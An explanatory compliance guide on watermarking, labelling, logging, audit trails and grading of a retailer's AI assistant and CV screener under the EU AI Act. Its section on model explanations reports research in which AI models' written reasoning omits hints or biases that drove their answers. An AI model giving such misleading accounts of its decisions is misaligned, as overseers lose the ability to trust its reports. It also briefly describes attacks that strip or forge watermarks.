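| The returns policy, translated into Finnish | No | The guidelines treat translation as a minor alteration |
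| A 300-word summary of a CV for a recruiter | Probably | The exemption for internal business use covers only strictly technical output |

Most of the assistant's replies are short, so the retailer may have little to mark. But it is unclear whether ten replies of 50 tokens in the same conversation count separately. A retailer that hasn't signed the Code should also write down why it relies on the threshold, because the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures compare with the Code's.

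### How a text watermark works

Plain text has nowhere to put a hidden label, so the mark must be in the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A watermark replaces the source of that randomness with one that somebody holding a secret key can check later. Claude, the family of models made by the US company Anthropic, uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that the key and the most recent words produce a seed, the seed produces scores for the candidate words, and the software favours those with good scores.

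A simplified version with a single round works like this:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few words, say four, and computes a number from them. The same key and words always give the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key.
2. It uses this number to give every candidate word a score of 0 or 1, as if it had tossed a coin for each.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's own probabilities. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, each draw is equally likely to produce either.
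4. If the two scores differ, the word that scored 1 goes into the text. If they are equal, another random choice settles it.

The published method extends this to a knockout tournament, with more candidates and fresh scores in each round. A detector doesn't need the model or the customer's question. It needs only the key and the text, from which it recomputes the score of every word. In text without the watermark, the scores average 0.5, like coin tosses. In watermarked text the average is higher. When the two draws produce different words, the winner scores 0 only if both candidates scored 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75. When both draws produce the same word, there is nothing to choose and the average stays at 0.5. If *c* is the probability that both draws produce the same word, the expected score is

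0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − *c*).

For an even choice between "grey" and "overcast", *c* is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625.

This formula shows why factual text carries so little of the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so *c* is practically 1 and the score is a coin toss. A refund confirmation that consists mainly of an order number, a date and an amount has the same problem.

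Detection fails on short text because unmarked text can match the pattern by chance. Suppose every token were an even choice between two. A marked text of 200 tokens would contain about 125 ones, against the 100 expected by chance, and unmarked text would reach 125 only about once in 4,000 tries. A marked reply of 40 tokens would contain about 25 ones, against an expected 20, and unmarked text would reach 25 about once in 13 tries. These figures only illustrate the effect of length, because real text offers fewer free choices and the full tournament extracts more signal from each one.

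Editing damages the mark because each word's score depends on the words before it. With a window of four words, replacing one word scrambles its own score and those of the next four. Light editing therefore leaves part of the pattern, but a complete paraphrase by a person or an unmarked model removes it.

### What a detection result shows

A positive result means that a marked model probably produced or processed some of the text. It does not show who had the ideas, whether the content is true, or whether someone changed it afterwards. If a person writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English text, but the ideas are still the person's. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions, some because they worried that readers would credit the AI with all the work. A recruiter at the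 retailer should therefore not reject applicants because a detector finds a watermark in their cover letters.

A negative result also does not show that a person wrote the text, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected, or a different model may have written it. Deliberate attacks make both positive and negative results less reliable. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes research from ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which attackers sent many queries to a watermarked model and learned enough to remove its mark or forge it on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50. They attacked earlier schemes, so we cannot tell from these figures how well Claude's would resist such attacks.

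The watermark also doesn't help settle a dispute with a customer. If someone sends a retailer a copied message that promises a full refund, a detector might show that Claude probably wrote it, but Claude's mark contains nothing about the user or the organisation. Only the retailer's records can show whether its assistant sent that message.

### Relying on the model supplier's mark

Few teams that deploy a model will build their own watermark. The guidelines and the Code both let a provider use its model supplier's mark, detector and test results, but the provider remains responsible for the outcome. If a supplier offers no mark, the retailer has to buy one from a third party or change models. A log of everything the assistant wrote does not by itself meet the Code's requirements.

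Anthropic announced in a help-centre article on 10 August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, and published a longer explanation on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported the change on 11 August. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, so the retailer's customers in Leeds receive marked text too. Users cannot turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's commentary, *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

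Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that the watermark covers, which now include many released before August. The watermark may be unreliable on six older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, if a team has changed the temperature or two related settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Teams often lower the temperature to make customer-service replies more consistent, so a retailer could lose the watermark without intending to.

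Detection is harder to arrange because Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open only to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to selected companies that must check their own output. The Code allows this restriction for text because weak results could mislead the public. It also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work with other companies' by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared detection service. The retailer should apply for access now, run a batch of its longer replies through the detector, and file the results with the model version and settings. It should repeat the test whenever either changes.

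Some of the text that Claude marks would be exempt, such as a letter it has only proofread. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, points out that the Act's exception for standard editing makes a watermark unnecessary in such cases but does not forbid one.

### The dispute over text quality

Anthropic's announcement angered people who care about prose. The technology blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) objected that the company was hiding a signal in Claude's word choices while calling it imperceptible. Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cited Google DeepMind's test on live Gemini traffic, where users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. In a separate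 study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* argued that the judges were data scientists or people who ask AI to write for them, not people who care about reading and writing. The software engineer Goedecke answered a different complaint, that the watermark replaces the model's preferred word with a worse one. It doesn't, because the unmarked model also chooses at random between words like "overcast" and "grey".

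Goedecke is right about the mechanism. In the single-round version above, the scores don't depend on what the words mean, so each draw is equally likely to win. Averaged over many keys, "grey" appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. 404 Media's objection is still partly valid, because ratings from chatbot users can't show that a poet wouldn't notice a difference. For refund emails, however, those ratings are close to the ideal test.

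### Labels on published text

A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must label the text visibly. This duty falls on the deployer. A watermark doesn't satisfy it, because readers have to be able to see the label without a tool.

"Published" means available to a fairly large and indefinite number of people, which excludes the assistant's replies to individual customers. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. Advertisements and product descriptions normally fall outside the duty unless they make claims about health, safety or sustainability. The retailer therefore doesn't have to label its description of a blue kettle, but it does have to label a page explaining which heaters it has recalled and why they catch fire, unless a person has reviewed the page.

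The exception for reviewed text requires human review or editorial control, and a named person or company must take editorial responsibility for publishing the text. A reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Checking the spelling, approving a text after a quick glance or having another AI system review it does not count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies. If someone asks a model to shorten a recall page after the safety manager has approved it, the page needs a new review or a label.

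The Code asks signatories other than media companies to record who has editorial responsibility, with that person's role and contact details, and to describe the staff and procedures that ensure review. They must also publish contact details. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that companies need not record each individual review. The retailer should still record each review of a recall page, in one line giving the reviewer's name, the date, the facts checked and the approved version. This takes a minute and is the only evidence that the procedure was followed for that page.

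If nobody reviews the text, the label goes at the top or near the headline. The Commission offers free icons. In its user tests, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without one, so the retailer should choose an icon with text. The review exception does not cover realistic fake images, audio or video. If the retailer makes a video in which AI-generated customers appear to test a real vacuum cleaner, it has to label the video even if its staff have checked it carefully.

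### Telling job applicants about the screener

Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as the retailer's screener, to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty therefore applies even when the recruiter makes the final decision. It takes effect in December 2027. The Act's introductory text says the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

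The retailer could put this on the application form, above the button for uploading a CV:

> We use an AI system to compare your CV with the job description and give it a score. A recruiter sees the score and decides whom to interview. If we turn you down, you can ask us to explain what part the system played.

Placing the notice there lets applicants ask questions, or request an adjustment for a disability, before the system scores them. The Commission allows companies to combine this notice with the one for chatbots, which would help if applicants also send questions to the assistant. If the retailer later uses the scores for promotions, it must first inform the affected employees and their representatives.

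Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of one of these systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Telling a rejected warehouse applicant that "our system found that other candidates were a better match" would hardly meet that standard. A useful reply might read: "The system gave your CV 41 points out of 100. It found no forklift licence, which this job requires. A recruiter read your CV, also found none and decided not to invite you to an interview."

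It is hard to know whether the second sentence is true. If the retailer asks the model afterwards why it gave 41 points, the model will produce a plausible reason that may have had nothing to do with the score. It is better to add a forklift licence to a copy of the CV and score it several times, because results may vary between runs. If the score rises to around 70, the explanation is probably sound. If it stays near 41, something else caused the low score, and the retailer needs to find out what before it replies.

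The EU's Court of Justice set a comparable standard under data protection law in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. People in that position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and giving them a complex formula is not enough. The retailer can meet such a request only if it has kept the CV, the job description, the instructions and the model version that produced the original score.

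## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A retailer can test its records by asking someone who has never worked on the product to explain an old decision. If the assistant refunded a customer in June, that person should be able to establish from the files in December why it did so and who authorised the version that issued the refund. The retailer could pick a refund at random, give its number to a colleague in the finance department and allow an hour. Many companies would probably fail this test. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how an output was produced.

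### What to record

To pass the drill, the retailer needs records of every request to the model and every change to the system, with an identifier that links them.

| For each request, record | Because |
|---|---|
| Time and deployment identifier | They lead to the change record in force at that moment |
| Exact model version, as returned with the reply | A product name can stay the same while the model changes |
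| Version of the system prompt | A one-line edit can change who gets a refund |
| Settings, such as temperature | They affect how much the answers vary |
| The customer's input | The same reply can be right for one question and wrong for another |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Somebody may have edited the returns page since |
| Tool calls, with the values sent and returned | They contain the order data the assistant received and the payment it made |
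| The output as the customer saw it | A second run may produce a different answer |
| Filter results | A filter may have blocked something, or been switched off |
| Human action: who, when and what they decided | Without it, nobody can tell the model's decisions from the staff's |

Records need to include the model's outputs as well as its inputs. Some teams plan to save only the inputs and rerun the model if a question comes up, but the model chooses its words partly at random, and the supplier may have retired it by then. Saving everything costs little, since 50,000 conversations a month at 100 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes.

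Teams most often neglect the last row of the table. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The retailer should therefore record which recruiter saw the screener's score, whether they opened the CV first, and what they decided.

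A change record shows what changed and why, who approved it and under what conditions, and which tests the new version passed or failed. It should cover every part of the system that can alter an answer, including the returns page, the filters and the refund limit.

### One refund, filled in

This is what the colleague from finance might find for a refund of £34.99:

| Request record | Entry |
|---|---|
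| Request and time | R-11482, 3 June 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Deployment | D-207, UK web chat |
| Model | The supplier's dated version identifier |
| System prompt | Version 41 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 400 tokens |
| Input | Request to return a kettle received as a gift; full text in restricted store, reference T-88101 |
| Retrieved document | Returns policy, version 12, section 3: gifts returnable within 45 days |
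| Tool call 1, order lookup | Delivered 26 April 2026, marked as a gift, £34.99 paid |
| Tool call 2, refund | £34.99 sent, payment system confirmed on first attempt |
| Output | Confirmation of the refund; full text under T-88101 |
| Filters | Personal data: passed. Refund limit of £200: passed |
| Human action | None required below £200 |

The deployment identifier leads to the change that put this version into service:

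| Change record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | CH-88, system prompt version 40 to 41, live as D-207 on 28 May 2026 |
| What | The assistant accepts the gift marker on an order and no longer asks for a receipt |
| Why | The May audit found wrong refusals of gift returns |
| Approved by | A. Korhonen, head of customer service, 27 May 2026 |
| Conditions | UK only, refunds below £200 |
| Tests | 397 of 400 saved gift returns handled correctly; the 3 failures attached |
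| Way back | Restore version 40 |

The colleague can now work out that the customer asked for the refund 38 days after delivery, that the policy allowed 45 days for gifts, and that Korhonen had approved a version that no longer required a receipt. The record also shows that Korhonen knew about three failed tests, which will matter most if this refund turns out to be one of a hundred fraudulent ones.

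### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but the request record has no line for it. The retailer can store that text but should label it as output, because it may omit whatever determined the answer.

*Language models don't always say what they think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) shows that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Two models were given multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to choose A even when it was wrong, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. On questions about people, the explanations also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, which should worry anyone using a model to screen job applicants.

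Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to each question and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Arcuschin and colleagues got a more favourable result in another 2025 experiment. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and counted how often the models argued plausibly for the same answer both times. GPT-4o mini did so in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The two results for Claude are compatible, because the second experiment planted no hint. Written reasoning may be sound in ordinary cases and still leave out an improper influence. For example, a model might grant a refund because the customer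 threatened to post a bad review, but cite only the returns policy in its reasoning.

Suppliers have since replaced all of these models, so their percentages don't apply to the retailer's assistant. Some suppliers also provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence.

The retailer can get a better record by having ordinary code, instead of the model, make part of the decision. If the code checks that 38 days is less than 45 and blocks the refund otherwise, the log contains a condition that every refund had to meet. The CV screener has no such rule, so the retailer has to rely on rescoring altered CVs.

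### A shared format for request records

If the retailer invents its own field names, every monitoring tool and outside auditor will have to translate them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does, including conventions for generative AI. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The kettle refund would produce a span for each call to the model, one for the document search and one for each tool call, all linked by a trace identifier. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span combines the operation with the model requested. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists later additions, including a span for document retrieval and an event for evaluation results, where the retailer could store its audit grades.

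The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, labelled them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names have already changed. For example, version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If the retailer adopted such a change in September, a December search for the new name would miss the June refund. The retailer should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record and keep a list of renamed fields.

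A standard installation can also leave out what an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision. The conventions make recording the text of prompts and replies optional, so a team that doesn't turn it on records timings and token counts but not the conversation. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but if a customer's refund wasn't in it, there is no trace to show how that refund was decided.

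### An audit trail for changes and approvals

Request records don't show who approved a system. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail, published in January 2026, to hold technical events and human decisions in one sequence. Software automatically records technical events, such as a finished evaluation, a deployment, a changed prompt template or a triggered safety filter. People enter three types of decision. An approval authorises something, such as a wider release. A risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each entry includes the decision's owner, the reason for it and the versions it applies to.

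Every event has the same few fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, and details. This lets an organisation write rules that software can check. The retailer could require, for example, that no deployment event appear without an earlier approval for the same version. The design also lets a supplier that won't share its logs publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless fields such as the model version. An auditor can later check that the entry exists and hasn't changed.

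The evidence for the design is thin. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library and described how the trail would help in two imaginary cases, at a bank and in a health system. They did not test it in a working organisation, and they list field experiments as future work. Chaturvedi and colleagues found the same weakness across the literature, where researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. The library shows that a team can attach such a trail to existing software with little code, but no one has shown that managers will write honest reasons in the approval field when they are short of time.

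### What a hash chain exposes

An audit trail is worth little if the person under investigation can quietly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues protect theirs with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

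Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new entry and h_(i−1) is the fingerprint stored with the entry before it. The library uses a standard function called SHA-256 and starts the chain from a fixed word. With fingerprints shortened to four invented characters, part of the retailer's trail might look like this:

| i | Record | Stored h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korhonen approves prompt version 41 | 7c1e |
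| 2 | Version 41 goes live as D-207 | b380 |
| 3 | Assistant refunds £34.99 under D-207 | 19fa |

Suppose Korhonen later replaces the name in record 1 with a colleague's. An auditor who recalculates the first fingerprint gets, say, 52d0, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If Korhonen also changes the stored value to 52d0, the mismatch moves to record 2, because record 2's fingerprint was calculated from 7c1e. Deleting record 2, inserting a new record before it or changing the order of the records also causes a mismatch.

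However, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can defeat the chain. The calculation requires no secret, so Korhonen could change record 1, recalculate all three fingerprints and leave a chain that passes every check. Cutting records off the end is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without record 3. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source where the trail should end.

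The retailer can close most of this gap by sending the latest fingerprint and the number of records to someone outside the team every day, such as its external auditor or a timestamping service. Korhonen could then rewrite only the records added since the last message. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest digital signatures for each writer, which help if the person editing the file can't access the keys.

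A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false when somebody entered it, or an event that nobody logged. If Korhonen approved version 41 without reading the test results, the approval is worthless, but the chain will still preserve it. The order of events also does not prove a cause, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. A rise in refunds after 28 May could be due to version 41 or to a faulty batch of kettles.

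### Logging duties in the AI Act

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, so they apply to the screener but not the assistant. From December 2027, the screener must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after release, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

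The Act doesn't specify which events a recruitment tool must log. It lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The retailer would do well to log which recruiters verified each of its tool's results.

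Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. If a vendor hosted the screener, only the vendor might control the logs, so the retailer's contract should give it the right to export them. Six months can also be too short. If an applicant is turned down in January and asks for an explanation in August, the retailer could already have deleted the log it needs to answer.

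The Act has no logging rule that protects a customer who argues with the assistant, but the retailer has a strong reason to keep those records too, because it can be held liable under ordinary law. Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place 15 months before the tribunal's ruling, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have to rely on the customer's copy to make its case.

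### The draft standards

Two standards are meant to describe good logging. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical requirements. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that, of the two, only the European standard can create a legal presumption of compliance.

Neither creates that presumption yet. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The German standards institute, DIN, now gives the international text a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European adoption as a final draft. The European standard is further behind. The version CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard, and the catalogue entry,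 *prEN 18229-1*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, about six months would remain before the duties apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed two earlier deadlines for the whole set and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The drafts are still useful as a checklist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as calling for logs during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, and for details of errors, including failed operations, retries and fallbacks. Without a record of retries, the retailer could not distinguish a customer who received two refunds from one whose first payment failed. The retailer can add these fields now and check them against the final text later.

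### Keeping enough without keeping too much

Records need detail to be good evidence, but EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Under the amended text of the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that law still applies to personal data handled under the Act's own duties. Customers also volunteer personal details that a shop doesn't want, such as the illness that stopped them from returning a coat on time.

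Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text. Their library stores fingerprints of each request and response, with a short preview that a team can redact. This protects privacy, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy is genuine. If no copy exists, nobody can find out what the assistant told the customer. The retailer therefore needs to keep the text, but can store it separately from the rest of the record, as in the kettle example. Most staff would see only the request record. Graders and complaint handlers could open the text, and the system would log each time they did. Restricting access also protects employees, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a refund can also show when a recruiter takes breaks.

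Software can remove card numbers, addresses and similar details before storage, but it will miss some and can remove too much. If it deletes every date because it might be personal, nobody can check whether the kettle came back within 45 days. The retailer should try the stranger's test on redacted records before relying on them.

Separate retention periods reduce the conflict further. One possible schedule is:

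| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary conversations | 6 months | Long enough for audits and most complaints |
| Text of conversations with a refund, refusal or complaint | 2 years | A dispute like Moffatt's can take more than a year |
| Request records without text | 2 years | They contain little personal data |
| Screener inputs, scores and recruiters' decisions | At least 6 months, longer where claims remain possible | The AI Act's minimum from December 2027 |
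| Change records | The life of the system; 10 years for the screener's technical documentation | The Act sets the 10 years for providers |

National practice can conflict with such a schedule. The Dutch data protection authority has long advised employers to delete rejected applicants' details within four weeks of the end of the procedure, or within a year if the applicant agrees. The retailer hires for a Dutch warehouse, and from December 2027 the Act will require it to keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, but an authority's advice is probably not enough to displace it. The retailer should probably keep the logs for six months, restrict access to them after four weeks and record its reasons.

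Bias checks need even more sensitive data. The amended Act lets providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they correct the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it doesn't belong in the ordinary log.

A customer may also ask the retailer to delete a conversation. The retailer can refuse in some cases, such as when the law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for legal claims. Otherwise it has to delete the text, and if the text is part of a hash chain, the deletion looks like tampering. The chain should therefore contain only a fingerprint of the text. Even a fingerprint can reveal a short text such as an eight-digit order number, because there are only 100 million possibilities and a computer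 can try them all in seconds. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this. When a customer requests deletion, the retailer deletes both the text and the random number and adds a record of the deletion. The chain stays intact, and a later auditor can see why the text is missing.

Suppliers commonly keep their own copy of inputs and outputs, often for up to 30 days, to check for abuse. Some offer approved business customers a zero-retention agreement, under which they don't store this data after answering. Such agreements often exclude features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files or conversations saved on the supplier's servers, so the retailer should check each feature it uses. Zero retention suits the screener because it sends whole CVs to the supplier. But it also makes the retailer's log the only copy, so if logging fails unnoticed for a week, nobody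 can reconstruct that week's decisions.

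## Checking live outputs: what to test, how many to sample, how to grade

The retailer checks its live assistant every month. It turns its policies into pass-or-fail criteria, draws a sample of real conversations, grades them, estimates the failure rate for all customers, acts on the result and files the evidence. The criteria come first because a grader can only count failures that the criteria describe.

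### Turning a policy into criteria

"Refund answers must be accurate" is too vague to grade. If the assistant approves the right refund but promises the money in three days when it takes ten, one grader will pass the answer and another will fail it. The retailer can replace the sentence with three criteria:

| Criterion | A conversation fails if | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | The assistant grants or refuses a refund against the returns policy in force that day | Order record, policy version |
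| Right amount | The amount in the reply differs from the amount the payment system sent | Tool calls |
| Right information | The assistant states a deadline, fee or procedure that the policy doesn't support | Full conversation, policy version |

Air Canada's chatbot would have failed only the third. It made no decisions or payments, but it told Jake Moffatt about a 90-day window that did not exist. Graders also need a way to mark cases that the policy doesn't settle, such as a gift whose buyer has already had a refund. If they mark many conversations this way, the policy needs rewriting before anyone blames the assistant.

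Criteria that a team writes without studying live outputs tend to miss what goes wrong in practice. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's ordering agent, which a Singapore coffee brand uses. A judge model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring faults, half of which fell outside all three criteria. They included phantom items in the cart, orders that customers could not confirm, and allergies that the agent forgot.

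The judge had often flagged such faults. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the cart, and it filed 113 of those under brand voice. The study covers one product, and software generated the test conversations, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But with little effort, the retailer can have two people read a hundred real conversations and write down everything that went wrong before it finalizes its criteria.

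The graders should read whole conversations. One of the coffee customers asked for a total, asked two questions about caffeine, and then wrote "just confirm my order". A grader who read only the last reply couldn't tell whether the agent confirmed the right order.

### Choosing which conversations to grade

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. Software picks 600 of the month's 50,000 conversations, and the failure rate among them is a fair estimate of the rate across all 50,000. The list it picks from must include every channel and language, as well as conversations that customers abandoned. But the sample will include few conversations of any uncommon type. If gift returns make up 4% of conversations, about 24 of the 600 will be gift returns.

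A stratified sample solves this by drawing separately from each group. The retailer then weights each group's result by its true share:

| Group | Share of all conversations | Graded | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift returns | 4% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Other returns | 26% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Everything else | 70% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The overall rate is 0.04 × 20% + 0.26 × 3% + 0.70 × 0.5%, or about 1.9%. Dividing 47 failures by 600 conversations would give 7.8%, which is too high because gift returns make up a third of the sample. The 0.5% is the least certain figure, since it depends on a single failure and represents most of the customers.

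A risk-targeted sample consists of cases where trouble is likely, such as complaints, refunds just under the £200 limit, payments that needed a second attempt, and customers who asked for a person. Staff can find faults quickly this way, but they can't use the sample to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose they read 100 complaints and find 40 wrong refusals. They can't convert that 40% into a rate for all customers, because they don't know how many people accepted a wrong refusal without complaining. Customer surveys have the same weakness. In the NIST survey *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner remarked that most people ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy answer them. The share of failures in a targeted sample also depends on how staff choose the cases. If they start to include everyone who asked for a person,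 the share may halve even though the assistant hasn't improved.

To calculate a rate, the retailer needs every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A sensible split is 600 conversations drawn at random or by group and 100 targeted ones, with results reported separately for each set.

### How many conversations to grade

Let p be the share of conversations that fail. The chance that one random conversation is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. If the retailer wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it sets the chance of seeing none to 5%:

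(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs in 0.5% of conversations, this is −2.996 / −0.00501, or about 600.

| Failure occurs in | Conversations needed | Grading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of conversations | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 5,990 | 300 hours |

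The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of conversations, so a company with five million a month would also need 600. But random sampling quickly becomes too expensive as faults get rarer, and the retailer has to rely on targeted samples and automatic checks to find the rare ones.

The same equation gives the highest plausible failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, that rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 600 clean conversations, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%. That still allows for 250 badly served customers a month, so finding no errors in the sample doesn't show that there are none. Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to their automated quality gate, which caught none of 23 defects that people had confirmed.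 Its true detection rate could therefore be as high as 13%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more conversations than spotting a fault. If 12 of 600 random conversations fail, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.5%, or 570 to 1,730 failing conversations a month. Halving that interval takes roughly four times as many conversations. Deciding whether this month is worse than last month requires a different test.

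### Rules, people and judge models

Fixed rules are the cheapest way to grade replies. A few lines of code can compare the amount in the reply with the amount in the payment log for all 50,000 conversations, with the same result every time. Rules also work for deadlines and replies in the wrong language. They fail when the grade depends on meaning. For example, no simple rule can determine whether "you should be fine to send it back" promises a refund.

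People can judge that, but they are slow and they disagree. For at least part of the sample, two people should grade independently and settle their differences by a written procedure. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends using their rate of agreement as the benchmark for any judge model. If two experienced employees agree on 90% of conversations, nobody should expect a model to agree with either of them on 99%. Graders also miss mistakes, so the retailer has to measure their error rates.

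A judge model receives the criterion, the conversation, the tool calls and the policy text, and returns a pass or a fail with a reason. It can grade every conversation overnight. Teams often justify one by its raw agreement with people, and this figure is misleading when failures are rare. If 2% of conversations fail, a useless judge that passes everything agrees with the human graders 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

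kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the useless judge, both agreements are 0.98, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge scores 1.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks. On the benchmark where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers, a judge with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap is probably because the raw figure leaves out ties. The judges' rankings also depended on the task, and one model ranked 5th on one benchmark and 20th on another. A judge's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will grade refunds.

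Judges do much better on precise questions than on matters of preference. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on the experts' preferences and 0.88 on answers that were objectively right or wrong. Two other studies fit this pattern. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched the human label on 152 of 164 pairs (93%) when judging whether two reviewers' comments made a similar point. Their tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is another reason to write narrow criteria.

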